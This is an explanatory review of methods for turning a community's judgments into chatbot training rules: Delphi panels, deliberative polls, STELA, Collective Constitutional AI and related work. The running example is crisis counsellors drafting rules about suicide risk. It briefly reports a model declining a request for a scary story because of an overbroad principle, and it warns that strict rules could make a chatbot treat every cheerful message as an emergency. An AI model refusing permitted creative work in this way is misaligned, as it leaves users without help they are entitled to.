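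Asking for reasons along with the scores would have exposed the split, but only if someone analysed the answers. In 62 percent of the studies Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the researchers did not report how they had analysed open-ended responses.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tried to fix this. They argue that the usual pursuit of consensus turns expert judgment into averages and general statements, and loses the conditions that experts attach to their advice. In their method, developed at Google Research, small panels of senior experts give a written justification with every rating. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplies summaries of published evidence and answers the same questions. A human facilitator then sorts each item into one of four categories:

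- Strong consensus: at least 75 percent agree, and their justifications match.
- Conditional consensus: the ratings vary, but the justifications name shared conditions that explain the difference.
- Operational consensus: 67 to 74 percent lean the same way, and the others have only minor reservations.
- Divergence: neither the ratings nor the reasons can be reconciled.

The counsellors' rule would fall short of strong consensus because their justifications differ. The facilitator might suggest adding "unless the person gives an ordinary reason for feeling calm". The five counsellors would accept this exception and the four would not, so it would count as divergent. The drafting team would at least know which part of the rule was unsettled.

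Speed and Metwally tested the method on fitness training. Panels of six senior experts rated 143 statements about endurance running and 159 about strength and mixed training, and reached consensus on more than 90 percent. By the time the researchers analysed the sixth expert's answers, no new themes were appearing, which they took as a sign that six experts were enough. But a single facilitator coded the justifications and decided which conflicts were reconcilable, so the consensus rate depends partly on one person's judgment. The panels also completed only one round, and Schifano and Niederberger count a study as a Delphi only if experts see interim results and can answer again. The experiment therefore supports collecting reasons more than it supports repeating rounds.

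A simpler remedy is to publish the statements that don't reach consensus. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British study with a small panel, set its threshold at 85 percent and reported the statements that never reached it as areas of divergence. A drafting team that did the same could keep unsettled statements out of the rules until the counsellors had dealt with the disagreement.

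### The 272-expert study of AI risks

Researchers have already used the Delphi method on a large scale in AI policy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and asked them to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Apart from a general question about their top concerns, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

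For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for a future with no new AI-specific precautions and once for a future in which companies and governments took cost-effective ones. They also rated how vulnerable and how responsible various groups were. In later rounds they saw charts of the earlier answers, other experts' anonymous comments, and AI-generated summaries of those comments.

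On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if no new precautions were taken. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With precautions, five risks remained above 10 percent. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable and assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

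Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus threshold only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. To reach consensus, an item needed at least 90 percent of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a minimum share exactly on the median. The main text gives that minimum as more than 60 percent, and the supplement gives it as more than 50 percent. Of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent reached consensus, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the rule itself. If the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have answered 5, so the requirement for answers exactly on the median is already met or nearly met, whereas a median of 3 does not require half of the experts to have answered 3.

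For severity, the paper reports the experts' average estimates and the remaining spread, without declaring a consensus. That was sensible, because the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. The paper gives no figure for how far the ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the final agreement came from the feedback and how much was there from the start.

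The output is a ranking of risks and a view of who should deal with them, but it contains no training rules. For example, "false information" ranks among the five most severe risks, but the ranking includes no criteria for deciding whether a particular model reply is misleading.

### Convergence and conformity

When a counsellor raises her rating from 5 to 7, she may have learned something from the feedback or she may just be conforming. Anonymity protects her from a senior colleague's disapproval, but she can still see what the majority thinks. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that seeing the majority view can by itself pressure panellists to drop legitimate objections, and that they may rely too much on early results. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which panellists were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75 percent agreement.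 They also suggest that some panellists go along with the majority just to end the study.

RAND's experiments partly answer this objection. In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues asked students questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, showed them the group's median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and then had them answer again. How much students changed their answers depended on how far they were from the median, as conformity would predict, but also on how far they were from the truth, which they had not seen. In two further experiments, students who answered again without feedback did not improve overall, so the feedback helped.

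These were questions of fact, though, and counsellors might be more willing to defer to colleagues on a question of harm. To check whether the two counsellors who changed their scores were persuaded or only conformed, the drafting team could ask them to judge some new replies about sudden calm in private. Their verdicts should have changed if the feedback persuaded them, but will probably be the same as before if they conformed.

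### Consensus and correctness

A panel can also converge on a mistake. Dalkey found that the average error of the group's answer rose in proportion to the spread of the individual answers. But the correlation between spread and error was only 0.26, so close agreement was weak evidence that the answer to any single question was accurate. The errors were also larger than chance differences between the students would explain, which suggests that many students were wrong in the same direction. Further rounds may not remove a shared bias like this.

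New information helps more than additional opinions. When Dalkey gave the students one another's reasons as well as the statistics, their accuracy did not improve. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran later added a relevant fact to the feedback, and accuracy rose significantly (*The Delphi Method, IV*, 1970). For the counsellors, a relevant fact might be what happened to callers who reported sudden calm, if a hotline has kept such records.

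Harm judgments can't be checked against known answers. Dalkey suggested three signs that a panel's value judgments have some substance: the ratings are not scattered arbitrarily, they converge after feedback, and two similar panels reach similar results. Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, looked for these signs in two groups of students who listed and rated what mattered in higher education and the quality of life. Most of the ratings clustered around a single peak, different groups agreed closely, and convergence was comparable to that on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that the method is suitable for values. The results show that the students held stable, shared opinions, but a shared prejudice would also pass all three tests.

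*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), also published by RAND, was much harsher. It called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and argued that properly tested questionnaires should replace it for anything beyond informal exploration.

The team can partly address this problem by testing each written rule on the held-out replies, which doesn't require settling what harm is. Even a rule with unanimous support could do badly on that test, as the biopsy case suggests. The test doesn't show whether the counsellors are right about what endangers callers, which only evidence about callers can establish.

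### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study with human participants typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced all the participants with language models. They gave one model five expert personas, each of which received the same evidence and produced an estimate with reasons. A mediator model summarised the answers without attributing them, and the personas then revised their estimates.

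To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked the panels to predict how often AI agents succeeded at three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the predictions correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, most of this accuracy disappeared, so the models were relying on what they knew about the agents. These tests used only one round, so they support pooling the models' estimates but provide little evidence about the effect of feedback.

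The researchers also used model panels to repeat three human expert studies, two on cybersecurity and one on rising sea levels, this time with two rounds. The model panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. In a study of ransomware, they differed systematically on one question. The written reasons showed that its wording was ambiguous, and when the researchers clarified it and ran it again, the estimates were consistent.

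All of these questions have numerical answers. Whether a chatbot should welcome a desperate person's calm is a different kind of question, and five personas of one model cannot replace the counsellors' collective judgment on it. The personas also share their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate experience. A model panel could still be useful before the first round, as an easy way to find statements that readers might interpret in two ways.

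### From a Delphi result to training

Saeri and colleagues did not use a panel's conclusions to train a model, and neither did Speed and Metwally or Lorenz and Fritz. A developer may have done so without publishing it, but none of these papers shows how well it works.

Statements that pass the threshold could become principles in a constitution or criteria in a rubric, with the panel's reasons and exceptions attached. However, the levels of support should not become the rubric's weights, because they measure how many counsellors want a rule, not how much harm a chatbot does by breaking it. A rule against describing a suicide method and a rule against sounding curt could both get twelve votes out of twelve, so the team would have to ask the counsellors separately how serious each violation is.

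## Judgment after discussion: deliberative polling and small-group deliberation

In a Delphi study the counsellors can read one another's comments, but they can't ask a question and get an answer. The four who objected to the reply about the biopsy may never learn why the other five think a clear test result makes the man's calm safe. In a discussion they could ask, and then judge the reply again. The aim of discussion is considered judgment, the view a person holds after weighing the main arguments and evidence on each side.

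A considered judgment is one person's opinion after discussion, whereas a first opinion may be little more than a guess. If nine people split five to four, talk for an hour and still disagree, they have nine considered judgments but no consensus. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, point out that unchanged opinions also count if they have survived the counterarguments. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, describe the ideal as a "full-consideration" attitude, the one a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe such an attitude, so organisers can only arrange a discussion that is likely to bring people closer to it.

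### Deliberative polling

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* sets out the method:

1. Random sample. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, typically a few hundred people, and invite them to a weekend of discussion.
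2. Balanced briefing. Participants receive material that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. Small groups. They discuss the proposals with trained moderators and agree on questions to ask.
4. Questions to experts. Experts who disagree with one another answer those questions in front of everyone.
5. The same survey again. Participants answer the original questions a second time, and the organisers report how the answers changed.

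In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin describe an extra questionnaire, given on arrival, that can help separate what people learned beforehand from what they learned at the event. Opinions can change substantially. When South Koreans discussed unification in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent.

Meta and the Stanford lab used the method in October 2023 to ask how chatbots should behave. Chang and colleagues report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals, while a control group of 1,108 answered both surveys without discussing anything. This table gives the percentage of participants in favour of four of the proposals, before and after:

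| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| They should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| They should be able to use emotional cues to give support, only if the user is informed | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
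| They should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |

Support can rise without opponents changing their minds. American support for using emotional cues rose by 6.5 points, but opposition also rose slightly, from 23.6 to 24.7 percent. On balance, the extra support came from people who had been neutral or had answered "don't know".

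The sample was also less random than the method's description suggests. The polling firm YouGov drew it from panels that people choose to join, and only 39 percent of those invited took part. YouGov then weighted the results to match each country on age, gender and education. The weighting doesn't correct for any other differences between people who will spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who won't.

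A second forum, in November 2025, asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it rather than inferring it from location or language. A developer could build in an approval step directly, but the preference for low-risk tasks is much harder to turn into a rule because somebody has to decide which tasks are low-risk.

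### What changes with a dozen colleagues

Much of this design doesn't work for a community of twelve or twenty counsellors. They are the whole community, so there is no larger population to sample. Percentages also mean little in a group this small. Each counsellor in a group of twelve counts for about 8 percentage points, so a shift as large as Spain's on humanlike chatbots would be two people changing their minds.

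Deliberative polling also works best on issues that participants know little about. The political scientist Marina Lindell cites studies in which people with less knowledge changed their opinions more, so experienced counsellors may not change theirs much. Their briefing should contain facts they lack, such as what happened to callers afterwards. The counsellors are the experts here, but someone who has used a chatbot in a crisis could answer questions that they can't.

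Participants in a deliberative poll are mostly strangers who go home after the weekend, but the counsellors have to keep working together, and some supervise others. It is therefore riskier for a junior counsellor to contradict her supervisor than for a member of the public to disagree with another participant.

The panel is also too small for a control group, since splitting it would leave six people on each side. The drafting team could instead use undiscussed replies as the control. Each counsellor privately rates 40 replies, the group discusses 20 of them, and everyone rates all 40 again. The other 20 should concern topics unrelated to the discussion, so that changes in their ratings show how much judgments shift without it.

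### STELA: from discussion to rules

The closest published precedent for what the drafting team wants to do is Google DeepMind's *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). It used a four-stage process to turn discussions with members of four historically marginalised groups in the United States into rules for chatbots. The participants' expertise was their experience of being women, Latina/o/x, African American or Southeast Asian.

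In the first, specialists in harmful speech, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, listed themes and examples for each group. The researchers then used a language model to generate both sides of hundreds of conversations per theme between a hostile user and a chatbot. They wanted borderline replies, so their prompts included phrases such as "subtly imply" and "well-meaning but". For each session, they picked 6 to 10 conversations that were neither plainly harmless nor very toxic. In one, a chatbot tells a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that he is no longer "underprivileged" enough for a scholarship because he has spent five years in industry.

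The second stage was eight online focus groups with 44 participants in all. Each participant first rated the conversations alone on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave reasons. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute discussion. After discussing each conversation, the participants rated it again without seeing one another's scores. In the first session for each community, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers added these to the material for the second session.

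In the third stage, two of the researchers separately went through their notes and the transcripts and wrote a provisional rule for each complaint or suggested improvement. For example, a participant's comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgmental towards the user. The researchers kept rules that only one of them had found. They then merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38.

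In the fourth, four experts compared the rules with the participants' statements and commented on how clear and faithful they were. A separate review checked the rules against safety practice, law and human rights, but the researchers left its suggestions out of the published set.

Bergman and colleagues then compared the result with rules that developers had written for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. These are the percentages for five of them:

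| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Impartial | 21.3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Humble | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Respects rights | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 13.3 |

The participants evidently cared about things that the developers had hardly mentioned, such as not treating one culture as the norm. But the percentages also depend on what the participants read. Someone who has just read a conversation about scholarships is unlikely to propose a rule against AI systems seeking power. The rule sets are also small, and Llama 2's had only 11 rules. The comparison covers the rules' topics, and Bergman and colleagues leave open whether rules made this way prevent more harm than a developer's.

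### Who chose the words

The participants supplied ratings, reasons and missing themes. The researchers chose and edited the conversations, wrote the rules and merged them. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not "fully participatory", because participants did not propose rules.

One merger shows how much this can matter. Three groups had produced provisional rules against making assumptions about users or what they want, one of which covered only "too many" assumptions. The merged rule forbids assuming anything about the user, including identity and intentions, "unless explicitly stated". The merger dropped the limit to "too many" and added intentions and the exception. The new rule is sensible in a conversation about scholarships, but in the case of the woman who gave away her dog, it would stop a chatbot from suspecting that she had decided to die, because she never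 said so. An expert reviewer who checked the rule against remarks about stereotyping would have had no reason to notice the problem.

The counsellors' drafting team could avoid some of this by taking each rule back to the people whose remarks it came from, along with a few replies that the rule would newly classify as harmful or acceptable. This would require another meeting, but the counsellors could correct any exception that nobody had asked for.

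In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) leave more of the wording to participants. Participants learn about the setting in which a model will work, talk to the model freely, label the values they see in its replies, and then meet to agree on the most relevant labels and define them. Soni and colleagues tried this process on a history tutor with two groups, students at MIT and professionals from India.

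The labels varied widely. MIT students described the same short account of Thanksgiving as "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased". Both groups used the word "bias", but the Indian professionals emphasised religious and colonial bias, while the students emphasised racial and cultural framing. A researcher who merged the two labels would have conflated different complaints. Only the people who used a label could explain what they meant by it, so Soni and colleagues recommend that participants define their own terms and attach examples.

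Researchers still had some influence. Early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and the labels became more about values after the researchers changed the training. CALMA also produces only dimensions for judging a reply, with definitions and examples. It doesn't settle how much of each quality a reply should have, or which should take priority when two conflict, so the counsellors would still have to write those rules.

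Samiksha, a project on health chatbots in India, involves communities in testing models. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and a partly overlapping group of 23 rated three models' answers. The process was more consultation than deliberation, because the researchers interviewed the organisations separately and combined their advice themselves.

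Some of the advice conflicted. One organisation preferred reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers condensed all the advice into four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The organisations had also emphasised that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, which is the same kind of advice as the counsellors' "It should have asked about safety". No criterion explicitly covers asking for details, partly because the test used single questions and answers.

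The criteria also left a lot open to interpretation. When two language models applied them, their scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, but only about 0.13 with the human raters' scores. The models gave almost every answer close to full marks, which tends to lower a correlation on its own, but they also overlooked missing information and subtle errors that the human raters penalised.

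### Status and polarisation

Discussion can change people's views for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Luskin and colleagues distinguish three patterns that critics of deliberation fear: homogenisation, in which opinions move closer together; polarisation, in which the group's average moves towards the nearer extreme; and domination, in which the average moves towards the initial view of the more socially advantaged members.

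Suppose the counsellors rate how harmful a reply is from 1 to 9. The supervisor gives it 9 and the other eleven average 5. After the discussion, the supervisor still gives it 9, while the others average 7 and their ratings are closer together. All three patterns are present. The supervisor may simply have had the best argument, but the scores can't show whether she did.

Polarisation can happen without a supervisor. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* gives the example of a jury deciding how much a company should pay for injuring a child. If the jurors already lean towards a severe award, discussion is likely to push them further, because most of the arguments they hear favour severity and nobody wants to seem soft on the company. Counsellors discussing harm have similar incentives, since a colleague who defends a borderline reply may look careless about suicide. The resulting rule could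 be stricter than the one most of them would have applied alone, and a chatbot trained on it might treat every cheerful message as an emergency.

Averages can also hide changes of opinion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that researchers should check whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If six counsellors call a reply harmful before the discussion and six do afterwards, nobody may have changed their mind, or three people may have switched in each direction. The second result suggests that they were responding to arguments and not just following a leader. The drafting team should therefore keep each person's ratings as well as the totals, using codes in place of names if necessary.

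Several remedies are cheap enough for a small group:

- Private ratings. Everyone writes down a verdict and a reason before the discussion, and gives a second verdict in private afterwards, as in STELA. Pseudonyms help less than they do in a Delphi study, because colleagues recognise one another's voices.
- Control over who speaks. Stanford's online platform manages the queue and prompts people who have been silent. In a meeting of counsellors, an outside moderator could do this, asking junior members first and the supervisor last.
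- Smaller sessions. Soni and colleagues suggest separate groups for people whose views a larger meeting might drown out. Junior counsellors could meet alone before the full group does.
- Mixed groups and prepared objections. The team can use the private ratings to put both views in each group, and the moderator can bring the best case for the less popular one.

### Does discussion reveal a norm or create one?

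When the counsellors reach a shared view of the biopsy reply in a meeting, they may have put into words a norm they already followed, or they may have made a new one. Bergman and colleagues lean towards the first account, describing deliberation as a way to elicit "latent normative perspectives". That account fits Collins's relational knowledge, which stays unspoken because colleagues don't need to be told it. The second fits the cases Hart had in mind, which nobody had decided because nobody had imagined them.

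The 2023 forum offers some support for the second. The share of German participants with no opinion on whether informational chatbots should put predictable answers ahead of edgy ones fell from 14.1 percent before the discussion to 2.7 percent afterwards. Agreement rose from 63.2 to 75.0 percent, while disagreement hardly changed. Many people apparently formed an opinion during the event, although they could have done so by applying a value they had long held.

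The drafting team can use the counsellors' verdicts from before the discussion to investigate whether it changed their norm. Suppose ten of the held-out replies welcome a sudden calm, and the discussion produces a rule with an exception for people who give an ordinary reason. If the rule matches nine of the ten old verdicts, the counsellors were probably judging that way already. If it matches only five, the team should ask them to judge the same ten again. New verdicts that fit the rule would suggest that the discussion changed the norm, while a mismatch would suggest that the rule is badly worded. Ten replies are too few to be sure. If two groups of six discussed the question separately and reached the same exception, that would be further evidence that the norm was there before.

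Often both will happen at once. The counsellors may always have cared whether calm had a cause, but decide only at the meeting that a partner's reassurance doesn't count as one.

If the discussion revealed a norm the community already held, the written rule describes that norm, and the team can use earlier verdicts to correct the rule. If the rule and the verdicts conflict, the team should suspect the rule's wording first. The team can also take the rule's examples from old cases.

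If the discussion created the norm, the text records a decision, and the old verdicts on that topic are out of date. A team that kept them as training labels would teach the model the old norm through the labels and the new one through the text. The text also has to include the reasons and exceptions in full, because neither a model nor a counsellor who missed the meeting can supply them from experience. Since the norm's authority comes from the people who took part in the discussion, the other members should have a chance to accept or reject it, for example by voting on the statement.

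## Collective constitutions: rules that members propose and vote on

A vote on a written rule shows whether members approve of it as a rule for the chatbot. Like a Delphi rating, it doesn't show whether they would apply it in the same way. Suppose all twelve counsellors vote for "The chatbot should respect the user's wishes." A man who feels hopeless then asks the chatbot to stop mentioning hotlines, and it agrees. Six counsellors find the reply acceptable because he asked for it, and the other six call it harmful. Members can also agree about a case without agreeing on a rule. All twelve marked the reply about the dog as harmful, yet they might vote down every sentence the drafting team writes to explain why.

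People may also endorse principles they have hardly thought about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies an old finding from opinion research to AI constitutions: most people agree with abstractions such as "be helpful", but may not have a considered opinion about them. Wording may also affect how much support a principle gets, as with "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Crisis counsellors have thought about their field more than most people, but even they can easily support a broad principle until a difficult case comes up.

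A collective constitution is a set of principles that members of a group propose and vote on. Researchers have mostly tried the idea with the general public, so a drafting team has to work out how much of it suits a small panel.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) announced that it had worked with Anthropic to train a model on a constitution written with public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but limited the sample to people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about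 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements.

The researchers then turned the statements into principles. Their choices could change the meaning at five points:

1. Seeding. They started the vote with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants in a pilot without examples had often been confused. But all 21 were general rules, which may have encouraged people to write general rules too.
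2. Moderation. They removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They rewrote others. "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users", which no longer covers harassment of anyone else.
3. Selection. They ranked the statements by a measure of agreement across opinion groups and took the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained that many, and they wanted the two to be comparable in training.
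4. Merging. They combined similar statements. One participant had written that the AI should "show concern for all" but keep its opinions to itself and stick to facts. The merged version says only that it should stick with facts over opinion, so the concern has disappeared.
5. Rewriting. They put each statement into the "Choose the response that..." form used in training. A ban on controlling humans became a preference for the reply "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which picks a winner even when both replies are unacceptable.

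Three people merged the statements independently, then settled their differences by consensus. The researchers tried to change as little wording as possible. These precautions limit individual bias, but the participants voted only on the original statements, not on the final principles.

The finished constitution had 75 principles, against 58 in Anthropic's. About half of the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution by Anthropic's usual method and kept everything else the same.

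| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large drop for disability. When people compared the models for harm, the resulting Elo scores were 0 and 22, a barely significant difference. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

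These results show that public input doesn't have to make a model less capable, but they don't show that the model follows the constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that and relied partly on example conversations. In one, a user asked for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one, while the public model declined, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Someone could support that principle without wanting a chatbot to refuse requests for horror stories. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to implement it, and suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour.

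Huang and colleagues also gave the constitution's principles no weights or order of priority, and left the model to handle conflicts between them. One principle favours the reply that most discourages self-harm, and another favours the friendliest. For the woman who gave away her dog, the friendliest reply might well be "I'm glad you feel at peace."

### A score for agreement across groups

The measure that Huang and colleagues used to select statements is called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups, so that people who vote alike end up together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the calculation. For each group, take the number of people who agreed with a statement, add 1, and divide by the number who voted on it plus 2. Then multiply the results for all the groups:

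score = (agrees₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agrees₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The added numbers make each group's share one half before anyone votes, and their effect shrinks as votes come in. Because the formula multiplies the groups' shares, a small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if everyone else supports it.

Four of the twelve counsellors think a chatbot should ask about safety whenever someone has recently been desperate, and eight don't. The table treats them as two groups and compares four statements. It also includes a rule from Remesh, another deliberation platform, that scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least.

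| Support among the eight | Support among the four | Total | Polis score | Lowest group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 75% | 9/10 × 2/6 = 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 75% | 7/10 × 4/6 = 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 75% | 6/10 × 5/6 = 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 4 | 100% | 9/10 × 5/6 = 0.75 | 1.00 |

An ordinary 75 percent threshold would pass all four statements. The Polis score ranks a statement that most of the smaller group rejects (0.30) below one that both groups support equally (0.47). But it gives a slightly higher score (0.50) to a statement supported by all four members of the smaller group and only five of the eight in the larger group.

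Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, found the same effect without the added numbers. If 70 percent of people are in one group and 30 percent in the other, and 60 percent of everyone approves of a statement, the statement scores 0.36 when support is equal in both groups. It scores 0.43 when everyone in the smaller group and 43 percent of the larger one support it. They mainly object that Polis and Remesh both rely on a single division into groups, which may miss other important disagreements. One of their alternatives needs no fixed groups. It looks at every pair of people who approve of a statement and adds up how much the two disagree about everything else, so a statement scores well if people who usually vote differently approve of it.

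The cut-off doesn't work for small panels either. The lowest-scoring statement in the public constitution scored 0.723. In a panel split into groups of eight and four, only a unanimous vote reaches that level, because one dissenter among the eight lowers the score to 0.67 and one among the four lowers it to 0.60.

Selecting for consensus also favors statements that hardly anyone could oppose, even when they give the model little guidance. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI divided over whether a chatbot should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the constitution included neither statement. It did include "Choose the response that has the most good qualities," which leaves open what the model should count as a good quality.

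### OpenAI's comparison of rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from replies instead of statements. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own. They did not have to read OpenAI's Model Spec.

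A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies using the Model Spec. On average, its rankings matched people's about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the 80 percent figure counts pairs of replies ranked in the same order, random rankings would match 50 percent of the time.

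This comes closer than a vote to measuring agreement on cases, but it tests the document together with the model that interprets it. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the 80 percent may therefore come from that earlier training.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec:

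- Automated drafting. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. The ranking model then applied the revised Spec, and the process kept proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
- Human drafting. A researcher read through the participants' preferences and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether people's written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it.

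In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to take account of indirect suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. The counsellors noticed the same kind of detail in the message about the dog. The conversation is only one example, and OpenAI found that the human method could not keep up with large amounts of feedback. But twelve counsellors produce much less material, so a drafting team has less reason to accept a method that misses such details.

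OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered safety policy and risks that a person ranking individual replies would not see, such as mass political manipulation. The company acknowledges that it did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so the wording may not match what the participants meant.

A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), introduced a dataset that pairs contested prompts with rubrics drawn from the crowd's values. Scores based on the rubrics predicted human rankings that had not been used to make the rubrics. That is better evidence that a text reflects people's judgments than a vote is, although a rubric for one prompt has much less to cover than a constitution.

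### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

Two people can disagree about a rule because they want different things or because they expect different results. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) try to separate these two kinds of disagreement. The public votes on objectives, meaning the outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and the values it should respect. Experts then write rules that they expect to achieve those objectives.

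The researchers tested this on three kinds of mental-health conversation: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans proposed and discussed objectives, and GPT-4 condensed the statements with the broadest support. Seven mental-health experts revised the wording in a workshop, and a second group of about 300 people voted on the revised objectives. An objective needed more than 75 percent support overall and more than 66 percent in every demographic group. The researchers call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. Support for the complete sets ranged from 96 to 98 percent.

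The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. Several experts then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. If four of seven experts expect a rule to help an objective and one expects it to hurt, the rule's weight for that objective is (4 − 1)/7, or 0.43. The rule's overall weight is its average weight across the objectives. GPT-4o scored how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the reply's final score was the average of those scores, weighted by the rules' overall weights. A reply that fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 and fully breaks one with weight 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

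On 65 replies, these scores correlated at 0.84 with the experts' own ratings of how well the replies served the objectives. The scores would rank a reply the experts rated positively above one they rated negatively about 96 percent of the time. Weighting all rules equally lowered the correlation only to 0.83, so the wording of the rules mattered much more here than their exact weights.

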